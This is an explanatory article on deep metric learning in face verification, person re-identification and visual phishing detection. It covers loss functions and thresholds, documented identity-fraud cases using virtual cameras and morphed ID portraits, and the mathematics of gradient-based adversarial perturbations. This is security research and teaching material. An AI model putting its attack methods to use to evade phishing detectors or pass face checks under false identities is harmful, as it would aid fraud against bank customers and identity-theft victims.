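# Deep metric learning in face verification, person re-identification and phishing detection, and what attacks on its embeddings do

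## Embeddings, references and thresholds

Deep metric learning trains a neural network to measure how alike two inputs are. The network turns each input into a vector, called an embedding, and training places the embeddings of similar inputs close together and those of dissimilar inputs far apart. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep Metric Learning* (Panum, Wang and colleagues, 2021) lists face verification, person re-identification and phishing detection among its uses. In all three, a computer makes a security decision based on the distance between embeddings, and the person it should catch can often influence the input.

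Face verification checks a claimed identity. For example, a customer takes a selfie, and the system compares it with what it has on file for the account the customer claims. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) lists phone unlocking, payments and border control among its uses.

Person re-identification means finding one pedestrian in footage from several cameras. An operator picks a cropped image of the person from one camera, and the system ranks crops from the other cameras by how closely they resemble it. The crops show whole bodies, often too far away for a readable face, so the ranking relies heavily on clothing, build and bags.

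Visual phishing detection looks for web pages that copy a known brand to collect passwords. It compares a page's logo or screenshot with stored examples from the brands it protects, then checks whether the page's address belongs to the brand the page resembles.

### From an input to a score

The new input is the probe. The stored examples are the references, and a set of them is a gallery or, in phishing detection, a reference list.

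Before a face reaches the network, a detector finds it in the picture and an alignment step moves the eyes, nose and mouth to standard positions. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018), which introduced one of the standard training methods, used five facial points to crop each face to 112 by 112 pixels. Its network turned the crop into an embedding of 512 numbers, which took the larger version about 15 milliseconds. A face system stores an embedding for each person it enrols, called the person's template. If it has several photographs of someone, it can average their embeddings into a single template, as *ArcFace* did.

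Systems usually scale each embedding to length one. All embeddings then lie on the surface of a sphere and differ only in direction, so the cosine of the angle between two of them can serve as the similarity score: 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle, −1 for opposite directions. Some papers use the squared straight-line distance instead. For two vectors $a$ and $b$ of length one, at an angle $\theta$, the two measures carry the same information:

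$$\|a-b\|^2 = 2 - 2\cos\theta$$

Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Let the stored reference be $r = (1, 0)$. The genuine customer's new selfie gives $p = (0.90, 0.44)$, and a stranger's selfie gives $q = (0.20, 0.98)$. Because $r$ lies along the first axis, the cosine with $r$ is the first coordinate, which is 0.9 for the customer and 0.2 for the stranger. The system declares a match when the cosine reaches a threshold, so a threshold of 0.5 accepts the customer and rejects the stranger. In angles, the customer is 26° from the reference and the stranger is 78° from it, and the system accepts anything within 60°. In squared distances, the customer is at 0.2, the stranger is at 1.6 and the limit is 1.0.

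*FaceNet* (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015) illustrates the same rule with a handful of real photographs in varying pose and light. A threshold of 1.1 on the squared distance, equivalent to a cosine of 0.45, classifies every pair correctly.

### Enrolment without retraining

An image classifier has one output for each category. If a company used one to recognise its staff, every new employee would require a new output, a set of training photographs and another round of training. In *Learning a Similarity Metric Discriminatively, with Application to Face Verification*, Chopra, Hadsell and LeCun gave this as their reason for not using a classifier. Classifiers of the time required all categories to be known in advance, with examples of each, and they estimated that the limit was about a hundred categories. Face recognition involves hundreds or thousands of people, most of them unknown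 to the developer, with only a few pictures of each.

Chopra and colleagues trained a network to produce a distance. Two copies of the network, which share the same weights, each process one picture. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are close together for two pictures of the same person and far apart for pictures of different people. No part of the finished network is specific to one person, so it can process a face that was absent from training as readily as one that was present. In their harder test, they trained the network on one set of people and tested it on 40 others.

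Enrolling a new person takes one pass through the network and one stored vector. A phishing detector adds a new brand in the same way, from a picture of its logo. Accuracy then depends on whether the distances the network learned on its training identities still hold for new ones. The choice of training loss strongly affects this.

### Contrastive loss

A loss is a number that measures how badly the network is doing on its training data; training changes the weights to bring it down. Hadsell, Chopra and LeCun (2006), in *Dimensionality Reduction by Learning an Invariant Mapping*, defined the contrastive loss on pairs of inputs. Let $D$ be the distance between the two embeddings, and let $Y$ be 0 for a similar pair and 1 for a dissimilar pair. Then

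$$L = (1-Y)\,\tfrac{1}{2}D^2 + Y\,\tfrac{1}{2}\{\max(0,\, m-D)\}^2$$

A similar pair adds to the loss whenever its members are any distance apart, while a dissimilar pair adds to it only when its members are closer than the margin $m$. Hadsell and colleagues compare this to two kinds of spring, one that always pulls similar points together and one that pushes dissimilar points apart until they are $m$ away.

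In the example above, with $m = 1$, the customer's selfie lies 0.45 from the reference and contributes a loss of 0.1, so training would pull it closer. The stranger lies 1.26 away, outside the margin, and contributes no loss.

The pushing term is essential because a network trained only on similar pairs could reach a loss of zero by sending every input to the same point, and would then match everyone with everyone.

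One of the paper's experiments shows that an embedding's tolerance for change comes from how the training pairs are labelled. Hadsell and colleagues took images of handwritten fours and nines and added copies shifted left or right by three or six pixels. In the first run, they labelled two images as similar if their pixels were close, and the trained network sorted the digits into five clusters, one for each shift. In the second run, they also labelled every image as similar to its own shifted copies. The clusters disappeared, and the network placed shifted versions of the same digit together.

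Face training sets do the same for lighting, pose and expression, because they contain many pictures of each person. They put no such constraint on changes that never occur in those pictures, and an attacker can search for those changes.

### Triplet loss

FaceNet replaced pairs with triplets. Each triplet has an anchor, which is a picture of some person; a positive, which is another picture of the same person; and a negative, which is a picture of somebody else. Write $f(x)$ for the embedding of picture $x$, with $x_i^a$, $x_i^p$ and $x_i^n$ for the anchor, positive and negative of triplet $i$. The loss is

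$$L=\sum_i\Big[\|f(x_i^a)-f(x_i^p)\|^2-\|f(x_i^a)-f(x_i^n)\|^2+\alpha\Big]_+$$

where $[\,\cdot\,]_+$ turns negative values into zero. The loss reaches zero when the negative is further from the anchor than the positive is, by at least the margin $\alpha$. Schroff and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.2.

With the stored reference as anchor, the customer's selfie as positive and the stranger's as negative, the bracket comes to 0.2 − 1.6 + 0.2 = −1.2. Because this is below zero, the loss is zero and the triplet does not change the network's weights. A stranger who resembled the customer, with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to the reference, would have a squared distance of 0.3 and produce a loss of 0.1.

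Most random triplets already satisfy the margin and contribute nothing to training, so finding informative ones was a large part of the work. Schroff and colleagues searched for them within batches of about 1,800 faces. The hardest negatives could collapse the network early in training, so the team preferred "semi-hard" negatives, which are further from the anchor than the positive but still inside the margin. They trained on 100 to 200 million face pictures of about 8 million people.

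The triplet loss only compares distances with each other. Schroff and colleagues argue that this suits faces better than the contrastive loss, because one person's pictures can spread out over a region instead of shrinking to a single point, but they did not test the two losses side by side. Because the triplet loss is relative, it also doesn't set the distance beyond which two pictures count as different people, so someone has to choose that threshold afterwards from measured scores.

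### Angular margins, and what systems train with now

Deng and colleagues objected to triplets because their number rises steeply as the training set grows and good semi-hard ones are difficult to find. They returned to classification, which FaceNet had rejected as indirect, and changed it so that training and use rely on the same geometry.

During training the network has a temporary last layer that sorts pictures into the $n$ identities of the training set. This layer holds one vector for each identity. With all vectors scaled to length one, the score of a picture for identity $j$ is $\cos\theta_j$, where $\theta_j$ is the angle between the picture's embedding and that identity's vector, so each vector acts as a centre for one person's pictures. Plain classification is satisfied once the correct centre wins. ArcFace makes winning harder by adding a fixed angle $m$ to the correct one before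 computing the score:

$$L=-\log\frac{e^{t}}{e^{t}+\sum_{j\neq y}e^{s\cos\theta_j}},\qquad t=s\cos(\theta_y+m)$$

This is the loss for one picture, and training averages it over a batch. Here $y$ is the picture's true identity, $t$ is its score for the correct centre after the added angle, and $s$ is a constant that scales the cosines. Deng and colleagues used $s = 64$ and $m = 0.5$ radians, or about 29°. A picture 30° from its own centre has a cosine of 0.87, but the loss treats it as if it were at 59°, with a cosine of 0.52. Training therefore keeps moving the picture towards its centre long after plain classification would have slowed.

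After training, the developers discard the last layer, along with its list of identities, and keep the network that produces embeddings. A model trained as a classifier can therefore still enrol people who were not in its training data.

With the same network and the same half-million training pictures, ArcFace reached 99.53 percent on Labeled Faces in the Wild, the standard verification benchmark, and a triplet loss reached 98.98 percent. The gap was wider on AgeDB-30, where the two pictures of a person were taken years apart. ArcFace reached 95.15 percent there, plain classification 92.33 and the triplet loss 89.98. The angles between embeddings explain some of this. For people in Labeled Faces in the Wild, none of whom were in the training pictures, both losses kept a picture within about 28° of its own person's centre on average. The nearest other person's centre was 67° away with ArcFace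 and 56° away with the triplet loss. The comparison comes from the paper that introduced ArcFace. FaceNet needed several hundred times as many training pictures to reach its 99.63 percent.

Later work cites FaceNet and ArcFace as origins. Face recognition has largely stopped using the triplet loss on its own, but it still uses margins. *FunFace* (2026) says that most current face models are trained with a classification loss plus a margin, and names ArcFace, SphereFace and CosFace as the three most common fixed-margin forms. SphereFace multiplies the angle, and CosFace subtracts a constant from the cosine. *Learning to Attract and Repel* (2026) also calls margin losses standard practice, but objects that a fixed margin treats sharp and blurred portraits alike. Two successors, MagFace and AdaFace, therefore vary the margin with image quality, which they estimate from the length of the embedding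 before scaling. *Low-Quality Face Recognition using Center Aligned Representations and Local Margin Constraints* (2026) considers this length insufficient by itself.

Accuracy has improved modestly since ArcFace. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025) reports that an ArcFace model accepts 96.03 percent of genuine pairs at a threshold that wrongly accepts one impostor pair in 10,000. A newer model trained with the AdaFace loss accepts 97.13 percent, but it also uses a different network and different training data, so the gain can't be attributed to the loss alone.

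According to *Person Re-ID in 2025* (2026), supervised person re-identification models still generally train on a weighted sum of a classification loss over the training identities and a metric loss such as the triplet loss. *Intra-Class Diversity Loss for Person Re-Identification* (2026) adds a term that preserves some variation among one person's pictures, which most losses are designed to remove. Here too, the system uses only the embeddings after training.

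### Three decision rules

Verification uses one comparison and a threshold. The customer claims an account, the system scores the selfie against that account's template, and a score at or above the threshold counts as a match. If the system keeps several references for one person, it can use the best score among them, as Chopra and colleagues propose.

Search starts without a claimed identity. The system scores the probe against every reference in the gallery and sorts the results. It may then give the probe the label of the nearest reference, as Panum and colleagues do in their analysis, or pass a ranked list to a person. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs public tests of face recognition algorithms, explains in *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) that ranked lists without a threshold suit investigations, where human reviewers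 judge the top candidates. Automated uses such as aircraft boarding also need a threshold. Without one, a search always returns a nearest reference, even if the person in the probe is not in the gallery.

Phishing detection follows the embedding comparison with a check of the page's web address. The detector first looks for a brand in its reference list that matches the page's logo or screenshot closely enough. If it finds one, it compares the page's address with the addresses the brand really uses, and flags the page if none of them match. If no brand matches, the detector has nothing to check the address against, and the page passes.

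### Two kinds of error

A threshold decision can be wrong in two ways. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between photographs of different people that the system declares matches. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons between photographs of the same person that it declares non-matches. To measure the FMR, NIST scores many pairs of photographs of different people and counts the scores at or above the threshold. The two people in each pair should be of similar age and the same sex and ethnicity, because a test full of obviously different people would understate the FMR.

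Suppose five comparisons of customers with their own templates score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.55 and 0.4, and five comparisons with strangers score 0.6, 0.45, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. No threshold separates the two groups, because the highest stranger score, 0.6, is above two of the customer scores.

| Threshold | Customers refused (FNMR) | Strangers accepted (FMR) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| 0.50 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
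| 0.65 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Raising the threshold keeps out more strangers but also refuses more customers, and lowering it does the reverse. Only a better embedding reduces both kinds of error at once. Real systems work at far lower error rates than these, and the operator picks the threshold to reach a target rate. NIST warns against reading a similarity score as the probability of a match, and notes that each developer, and often each version of an algorithm, has its own scale. A threshold of 0.5 in one product therefore can't be carried over to another.

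Search makes false matches more likely, since a stranger has to score low against every entry in the gallery to be rejected. If the false match rate were one in 100,000 and the comparisons were independent, searching a gallery of 10,000 people would falsely match a stranger about 10 percent of the time.

The rates also differ between groups of people at the same threshold. In one NIST example, searches produced false positives about 200 times as often for East Asian women as for European women. Some of that gap may come from the gallery, which held 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 East European women, so searches for East Asian women had more chances of a false match. The rest would come from how well the algorithm tells members of each group apart. An average FMR can therefore hide a much higher FMR for some groups.

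### The vocabulary of attacks

FMR and FNMR measure errors that nobody is trying to cause. An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, often too small for people to notice, computed to alter a model's output. An impersonation attack makes the probe match another identity that the attacker has chosen. An evasion attack stops the probe from matching its true identity or brand. Papers on faces often call evasion "dodging". Kilany and Mahfouz call it "obfuscation" and use "evasion" for any attack on a model in use.

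In the two-dimensional example, an impersonator has to move the stranger's embedding from 78° to within 60° of the customer's template. A customer trying to avoid recognition has to move their own from 26° to beyond 60°. Under a search rule without a threshold, passing 60° does not in itself prevent recognition. Some other reference has to be closer than the customer's template. Evasion is the natural goal for an attacker who builds a phishing page, because the address check never runs once the copied logo no longer matches its brand.

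How an attacker finds such a change depends on what they know about the model. In a white-box attack, they have access to its internals, including its weights. In a black-box attack, they do not, so they work from the system's outputs or from a different model that they have. An attack transfers if it succeeds on a model other than the one the attacker used to prepare it.

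## What an attacker can control

An input passes through a sensor, software, the network and a comparison with a reference before the system makes a decision. An attacker may know about the model and may also be able to interfere at any of these steps. *Biometric data injection attack detection*, a 2024 European specification available through iTeh Standards, refers to the international standard ISO/IEC 30107-1, which lists nine points of attack on a biometric system. For the three uses here, these can be grouped into five: the object in front of the sensor, the data stream behind it, the stored reference, the score that comes back, and the model.

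### From the sensor to the model

In a presentation attack, the attacker shows the camera something false, such as a mask, a printed photograph or a video on a screen. The attacker needs to be in front of the camera but needs no access to the software. They have little control over the resulting pixels, because printing, distance, lighting and the camera's processing all alter a pattern before it reaches the network. In person re-identification, the attacker presents their own body and whatever they wear or carry.

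An injection attack bypasses the camera by feeding false data into the software behind it. The European specification defines it as replacing the sample captured from the user with another before feature extraction, the step that produces the embedding. The attacker needs control of the capture device or the connection from it, which is hard to get at an airport gate, where the operator owns the camera, but easy when a bank checks a customer at home through the customer's own phone. Injection also gives the attacker exact control over pixel values, so a faint perturbation that a camera would blur can reach the software intact.

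Phishing detection has no camera, so the distinction between presentation and injection attacks doesn't apply. The detector renders a page that the phisher wrote and takes a screenshot of it.

The reference is usually harder to control than the probe, because an existing template sits on a server or inside a phone, and replacing it takes a break-in or a corrupt enrolment. When someone opens a bank account, however, the bank may have no template for them, so it compares their selfie with the photograph on an identity document. The applicant supplies both, so someone who can forge the document can choose the reference as well as the probe.

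Scores are available to anyone who can submit probes and read the response. An attacker can see from a numerical score whether the last change brought the probe closer to the template, but a bare acceptance or refusal shows only which side of the threshold the probe fell on.

An attacker with access to the model can calculate which changes will move an embedding instead of finding them by trial. Kilany and Mahfouz point out that developers usually keep their models' parameters private, so outsiders prepare attacks on a surrogate and hope they transfer to the target. They also describe an intermediate case, in which the attacker uses the target model to train a second network that generates adversarial images. The attacker no longer needs the target once that network is trained, so temporary access can be enough. An attacker who can reach the training data can also poison it so that the model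 learns something false.

### Three attackers compared

| | Face verification | Person re-identification | Visual phishing detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the probe | The person claiming an identity, often from their own phone | The operator, who picks a crop from camera footage | The phisher, who writes the page |
| Who supplies the references | The service, from enrolment; at account opening, often the applicant, through an identity document | The operator's other cameras | The detector's developers, from genuine logos and pages |
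| What the attacker usually wants | To match one chosen person | To stop crops of themselves from matching across cameras | To match no protected brand |
| What must look normal to a human | The face and document, if staff review them | Clothing and behaviour, to people nearby | The page, to the victim |
| How many tries they get | As many as the service allows for each account, and more with other victims' accounts | One pass in front of each camera, usually without feedback | As many pages as they can publish, plus private tests on any detector they can run |

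An account thief controls the image but not the template. If no employee looks at the image, it only has to pass the automated checks, including a face detector that must find a face in it. Whether the perturbation is visible matters to this attacker only when a person reviews the case, though research papers often require it to be invisible.

A phisher can change pixels far more freely than someone attacking face verification or person re-identification, but has to convince a more demanding viewer. The phisher can redraw the logo, move it, or replace it with text, as long as the victim still believes the page belongs to the brand.

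A passer-by trying to evade re-identification has the least control. They choose their clothes and perhaps a bag, but not the camera angle, the lighting or the crop that an operator will use as the probe. To evade a match, they need the embeddings of their crops from different cameras to move apart. A change that shifted all the embeddings in the same direction would achieve little, since they could still lie close together.

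### When nothing matches

Every threshold rule needs an outcome for probes that match no reference, and in face verification that outcome is rejection. An impostor therefore has to move the probe's embedding into the region around one particular template, and the attack fails if the embedding lands anywhere else.

With the 60° limit from the earlier two-dimensional example, the matching region covers a third of the circle. The same limit would cover a quarter of the surface of an ordinary sphere. It would cover less than one part in $10^{33}$ of the sphere of 512-dimensional embeddings that ArcFace uses, so a random direction would practically never match.

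That figure overstates the security of a face check, because real faces do not spread evenly over the sphere. The FMR is a better measure of the region. An FMR of one in 10,000 means that an average stranger has a one in 10,000 chance of matching a given template without trying.

The attacker's task also becomes easier if breaking into any account is enough. In *Generalized Attacks on Face Verification Systems*, Nazari, Branco and Jourdan (2023) computed "master faces", images that each match many people. With full access to a FaceNet model, they altered one source photograph into nine versions that look identical to a casual observer. Together, these matched between 57.27 and 58.5 percent of the identities in the test database. An earlier method, which generated artificial faces, had covered 43.82 percent with nine images. The result shows how much the small regions that match each person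 can overlap in one model whose weights the attacker has. It does not give the success rate against a matcher the attacker has never seen.

A phishing detector needs the opposite default and has to pass pages that match no brand on its list, since most of the web has nothing to do with those brands. An exact copy of a brand's logo has an embedding inside that brand's region, and almost any change that moves the embedding out of the region lets the page pass. The exception is a change that moves it into another protected brand's region, where the page would still be flagged because its address does not belong to that brand either.

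Nazari and colleagues count any image that fails to match a given face as dodging it, so nearly every photograph of a stranger qualifies. Dodging is difficult only when people must still recognise the face. A phisher similarly needs a logo that the detector fails to match but people still recognise.

A ranked search sorts results by similarity instead of accepting or refusing them, so the attacker only has to affect the order. For example, an operator might review the first 20 results, and a change of clothing might lower the suspect's true match from a cosine of 0.8 to 0.6. If 20 crops of other people score above 0.6, the operator doesn't see the true match, even though it would have passed a threshold of 0.5. This is more likely in a larger gallery, which contains more people who look similar, and less likely if the gallery has several crops of the suspect, because all of them have to drop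 out of the first 20.

These defaults depend on the system's purpose, and face recognition does not always refuse by default. Nazari and colleagues mention a company that allegedly used face recognition to keep out lawyers whose firm represented its opponents in a lawsuit. A venue that uses a watchlist this way admits anyone who does not match, so a barred visitor only needs evasion. The same is true when an agency searches its records for people who already hold a document under another name, a use that Kilany and Mahfouz describe. Some attackers need both evasion and impersonation. Nazari and colleagues describe a scenario in which a wanted criminal applies online for a licence in someone else's name. The photograph has to match the victim and avoid matching the criminal, but still look like the criminal to a human.

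### Entry points in documented crime

ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the US non-profit MITRE, includes a tax fraud in Shanghai that began in 2018. According to PromptRiskDB's copy of the record, *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System*, the attackers bought personal data and high-definition face photographs on the black market and used them to register accounts in the tax system. They then turned the photographs into videos with realistic movements such as blinking, and used a virtual camera application on modified phones to send these videos to the face check. In South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*, one suspect explains that the phone's camera would not start and the system received the prepared video instead.

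This was an injection attack on the probe. The matcher may have worked as its developers intended, because the video did show the victim's face, and its embedding would lie close to that of another picture of the victim. A good photograph was enough to produce an embedding in that small region. The system failed because it assumed that a live person was in front of the camera.

Some later accounts overstate the money involved. A fact sheet from MITRE (2023) mentions losses of over $77 million, and the AI Vulnerability Database, AVID (2023), says the pair fraudulently collected that amount. The South China Morning Post reports that the false invoices were worth 500 million yuan, or $76.2 million. The group issued the invoices to clients, so their value is not the amount it stole or earned.

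Police in Ahmedabad, India, have described a similar use of photographs in a presentation attack on Aadhaar, the country's national biometric identity system. According to NDTV's *Gemini To Meta*, a gang generated videos of victims blinking and showed them on screens during official verification. The gang could then change the phone number on a victim's Aadhaar record and receive the victim's one-time passwords. It then opened bank accounts and applied for loans. Four people were in custody at that point, and NDTV's *Interstate Gang Used Deepfakes To Commit Aadhaar Loan Fraud, Busted* reports three further arrests.

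*8 arrested over running Hong Kong scam ring* (South China Morning Post, 2025) describes fraudsters who changed the reference image by merging their own faces with the portraits on lost identity cards. The two-dimensional example shows why this can work. The customer's template and the stranger's selfie are 78° apart, too far for a match at a limit of 60°. If a blend of the two faces had an embedding halfway between them, it would be 39° from each and match both. A real network may not put the blend exactly in the middle, but the limit leaves a margin of 21° for each match.

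Police said 30 of the group's 44 recorded attempts to open accounts succeeded. Francis Fong Po-kiu, honorary president of the Hong Kong Information Technology Federation, told the South China Morning Post that banks have no way to verify the faces of all Hongkongers. A forged card and a matching selfie can pass because the bank has no independent picture to compare them with.

The Hong Kong government has since described an October 2025 police operation against a syndicate that also replaced the portraits on lost cards. The syndicate passed the face checks of online banking systems and opened 19 accounts. Police arrested 23 people. A South China Morning Post report, apparently on the same operation, says the activity ran from September 2024 to April 2025. That period includes the month of the earlier arrests, so the two sets of figures may overlap.

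The most detailed account from a court comes from Amsterdam. Dutch News' *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* (2026) reports that the court heard the defendant had collected some of the identity documents by advertising a flat and asking prospective tenants for copies. He was accused of opening 46 accounts at the bank ABN AMRO, and the verdict put the number at 47. Security.NL's *Man krijgt celstraf voor oplichten van ABN Amro met behulp van deepfakes* lists his three methods: he submitted selfies that blended his own face with the face on the document, put blended portraits on documents, and pasted other existing photographs of the victims onto documents. The blended selfies changed the probe, and the altered documents changed the reference. The court sentenced him to two and a half years in prison, six months of it suspended.

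Dutch prosecutors described the case as the injection of false biometric data. According to Security.NL's *OM eist celstraf voor omzeilen van ID-scan en verificatiemethodes van bank*, the bank's investigation began with an account that had a passport showing a woman and a selfie showing a man. A person comparing the two pictures would probably have stopped that application.

In August 2026, Spanish police announced an arrest in a case that combined both types of attack. Help Net Security's *Split-second deepfake glitch blows digital certificate fraudster’s cover* (2026) describes a man who joined video identity checks while software replaced his face with the one on a forged identity card. The altered video was an injection attack, but the card was a physical object in front of the webcam, lit with coloured bulbs to imitate its security features. He made 38 attempts using the identities of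 more than 30 people, until the software glitched during a call and exposed his real face. Police have not disclosed how many attempts succeeded.

We can learn little from these cases about how often face checks fail. In an earlier Hong Kong case, lenders granted four of up to 90 loan applications, according to The Standard's *Six arrested for defrauding HK200000 using deepfake face swap program*. Lenders also refuse loans for reasons unrelated to faces, so four in 90 is not an attack success rate. But the cases show that fraudsters can make dozens of attempts by spreading them over many identities and institutions, which a limit on retries for a single account would not prevent.

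Official warnings are broader than the court and police accounts. *AI-Generated Deepfake Being Used To Bypass KYC, Facial Authentication* (ETV Bharat, 2026) covers an advisory from India's cybercrime agency about criminals who draw people into video calls and record them blinking, speaking and turning their heads. The criminals then use the recordings to build a digital replica. Interpol says 55 percent of the cybercrime reported in Africa in 2025 had an AI component, according to Biometric Update's *AI fraud pushes identity defenses toward IAD and continuous verification* (2026). That figure covers all cybercrime, so it doesn't measure how common attacks on face checks are.

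### Have criminals used computed perturbations?

No report of these criminal cases describes an adversarial perturbation computed against a deployed face matcher. MITRE calls the Shanghai fraud an "adversarial attack" in its fact sheet, and AVID files it under "Adversarial Example", but the published descriptions are of animated photographs and a hijacked camera. The blended portraits in Hong Kong and Amsterdam come closer in effect, since they brought a reference within range of a second person, but they can be made with image editing alone, without any calculation on the matcher.

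Researchers have gone further in exercises. PromptRiskDB's *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures* summarises a test in which MITRE's AI Red Team attacked a commercial face identification service in the physical world, combining conventional intrusion techniques with attacks specific to machine learning to try to cause a targeted misclassification. In another ATLAS case, described in SecurityBrief's *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (2025), testers from the biometrics company iProov used face-swap tools and a virtual camera in a test environment to pass an identity check under a false identity. This case demonstrates injection rather than a computed perturbation.

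The lack of a criminal case is weak evidence that criminals have never tried such an attack. A visible glitch gave away the man in Spain, and a mismatch between a woman's passport and a man's selfie alerted the Dutch bank. A perturbation designed to be unnoticeable would produce neither clue. The public would learn of it only if the bank kept the submitted image and examined it for that kind of manipulation, and the police then published the detail. Few cases would therefore be reported whether such attacks are rare or merely go undetected.

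Attacks on embeddings may be rare in identity fraud because criminals have easier methods. A criminal with a victim's photograph and control of a phone's camera feed can attempt an impersonation without a surrogate model or any knowledge of embeddings, and a forged identity document can remove the need to match an independent reference. This reasoning does not apply to phishing, where the attacker wants to avoid a match and can alter a logo with ordinary design tools.

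## How a small change to an input moves its embedding

An attacker who has a model's weights can treat an attack as an optimisation problem. They look for the change to the input, within a fixed limit, that moves its embedding as far as possible in the direction they want. Let $x$ be the probe, $\delta$ the change, $f$ the network and $r$ the embedding of the reference. With embeddings of length one, the similarity score of the changed probe is the cosine $s(x+\delta)=f(x+\delta)\cdot r$, and the two attacks are

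$$\text{evasion: }\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} s(x+\delta)\qquad\qquad\text{impersonation: }\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} s(x+\delta)$$

The limit $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget. In evasion, $r$ is the template of the person in the picture, or the genuine logo that a phisher has copied. In impersonation, $r$ is the victim's template. Panum and colleagues also formulate the problem as finding the smallest change that makes the nearest reference one with a different label. Experiments usually fix the budget instead, because this gives every model the same test.

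An evader doesn't need the template and can simply move a picture's embedding away from its original position. In *Dithering Defense*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) attacked image search by lowering the cosine between the embeddings of a picture and its altered copy. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) instead increases the squared distance between the two embeddings. The embeddings of other pictures of the same person usually lie near the original embedding, so if the copy's embedding is far from the original, it is probably far from them too.

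### The gradient and the step

The attacker needs to know which way to change each of the thousands of values in the image. The gradient of the score gives this, as a list of rates: how fast the score rises as each value rises. For the distance $d=\|f(x)-r\|$, Panum and colleagues derive

$$\nabla_x d=\frac{1}{d}\,\big(f(x)-r\big)^{T}J(x)$$

The Jacobian $J(x)$ is a matrix with a row for each number in the embedding and a column for each value in the image. Each entry is the rate at which that embedding number changes with that image value. The rest of the formula is the unit vector from the reference's embedding to the probe's. Multiplying the two converts this direction in embedding space into a direction in pixel space.

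For a face crop of 112 by 112 pixels and an embedding of 512 numbers, the table would have about 19 million entries, but the attacker never has to write it out. Training uses a backward pass through the network to compute how the loss depends on the weights. The attacker can use the same pass, with the weights fixed, to compute how the distance depends on the pixels. This takes about as much computation as a training step on one picture.

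The formula does not work when $d$ is zero, which is where an evader starts if they use the picture's own embedding as the reference. Moving in any direction from there increases $d$, with no single steepest direction, so the evader starts from a slightly randomised copy of the picture instead.

The standard method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Ke (2025), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Deep Metric Learning*, gives its general form, which for impersonation becomes

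$$x_{t+1}=\Pi\big(x_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x s(x_t))\big)$$

The attacker computes the gradient at the current image, raises every value whose gradient is positive by a small amount $\alpha$, and lowers every value whose gradient is negative by the same amount. The projection $\Pi$ then brings any value outside the budget or the valid pixel range back within those limits. The attacker repeats these steps from the new image. For evasion, the plus sign in front of $\alpha$ becomes a minus.

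### What the budgets allow

An $\ell_\infty$ (l-infinity) budget caps the change to any single value. If values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.01 lets each one rise or fall by up to 0.01, which is about two and a half of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. Many papers give budgets in those steps, such as 1/255 or 4/255. An $\ell_2$ budget caps the length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. It permits a large change to a few pixels if the others hardly change.

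An $\ell_\infty$ budget limits the change to each input value separately, so the best first step changes every value by the full amount allowed. This is why the formula above uses only the sign of the gradient. An $\ell_2$ budget limits the combined size of the changes, so the best first step is proportional to the gradient.

Both budgets only roughly approximate what people notice. Shifting a picture one pixel sideways would change the pixels at every sharp edge by more than most budgets allow, though nobody would see the difference. An account thief whose selfie nobody reviews can exceed either budget, so tests at 0.01 understate what that attacker can do.

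### A worked example

The gradient in this example is an invented round number, chosen to show the arithmetic. A colour image of 112 by 112 pixels has 112 × 112 × 3 = 37,632 values. Suppose that the score changes by 0.001, on average, for each unit of change in one value. No single pixel then matters: moving one value by the full budget of 0.01 shifts the cosine by 0.00001. But the attacker can choose the sign of every change so that all of the shifts add up:

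$$0.01\times 37{,}632\times 0.001\approx 0.38$$

For the stranger from the earlier example, the cosine with the customer's template rises from 0.2 to 0.58, above the threshold of 0.5. The angle between the stranger's embedding and the template falls from 78° to 55°.

Random noise of the same size would barely change the score, because about half of its changes would raise it and the other half would lower it. If every gradient had the same size, random changes of 0.01 would typically shift the cosine by about 0.002, roughly a two-hundredth of the attack's effect. A network can therefore tolerate grain and compression well and still be easy to attack.

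This first-order estimate assumes that the gradient stays the same as the image changes, so it becomes inaccurate as the change grows. With a budget of 0.03, it would predict a cosine of 1.33, but a cosine can't exceed 1. Part of the error comes from the geometry of the sphere, since each degree the embedding moves adds less to the cosine as it nears the template. The rest comes from the network, whose gradient can change direction or size after a small change to the image. PGD deals with this by recomputing the gradient after each step.

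A pixel value that is already at its maximum can't rise. An ordinary image file also stores pixel values in whole steps, so a budget of 0.01, or 2.55 steps, permits a change of only two steps. The estimated gain from two steps is 0.295, which brings the cosine to 0.495, just below the threshold.

### How this differs from attacking a classifier

An attack on an image classifier usually raises the output for a wrong category or lowers the output for the right one. A matcher has no such outputs, because developers discard the classification layer after training. The attacker can instead use the gradient of the distance between the input's embedding and any reference embedding.

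Bai, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Metric Attack and Defense for Person Re-identification*, explain why putting the classifier back and attacking it would be a poor substitute for attacking the distance between embeddings. An attack on the classifier pushes pictures across a boundary between training categories, but two pictures of the same person can cross it together and remain close to each other, so the system still matches them. Bai and colleagues therefore attacked the distance itself. They altered the gallery images and left the probe alone, though the formulas work equally well either way because distance is symmetric. In the example they illustrate, changes that people would not notice lowered the similarity between two pictures of one person from 0.829 to 0.105 and raised the similarity between pictures of two different people from 0.120 to 0.803.

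The attacker also has a much wider choice of targets. A targeted attack on a classifier has to pick from a fixed list of categories. In an embedding space, the attacker can target someone who enrolled years after training ended, and needs only that person's embedding. They can also target a point where no training identity lies, such as one between two customers' templates that is close enough to match both. Master faces exploit this kind of overlap.

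The service computed the stored template in advance, so, as Ke points out, the attacker can move only one of the two vectors. If a system instead groups unlabelled pictures by distance, an attacker may be able to change both pictures in a comparison.

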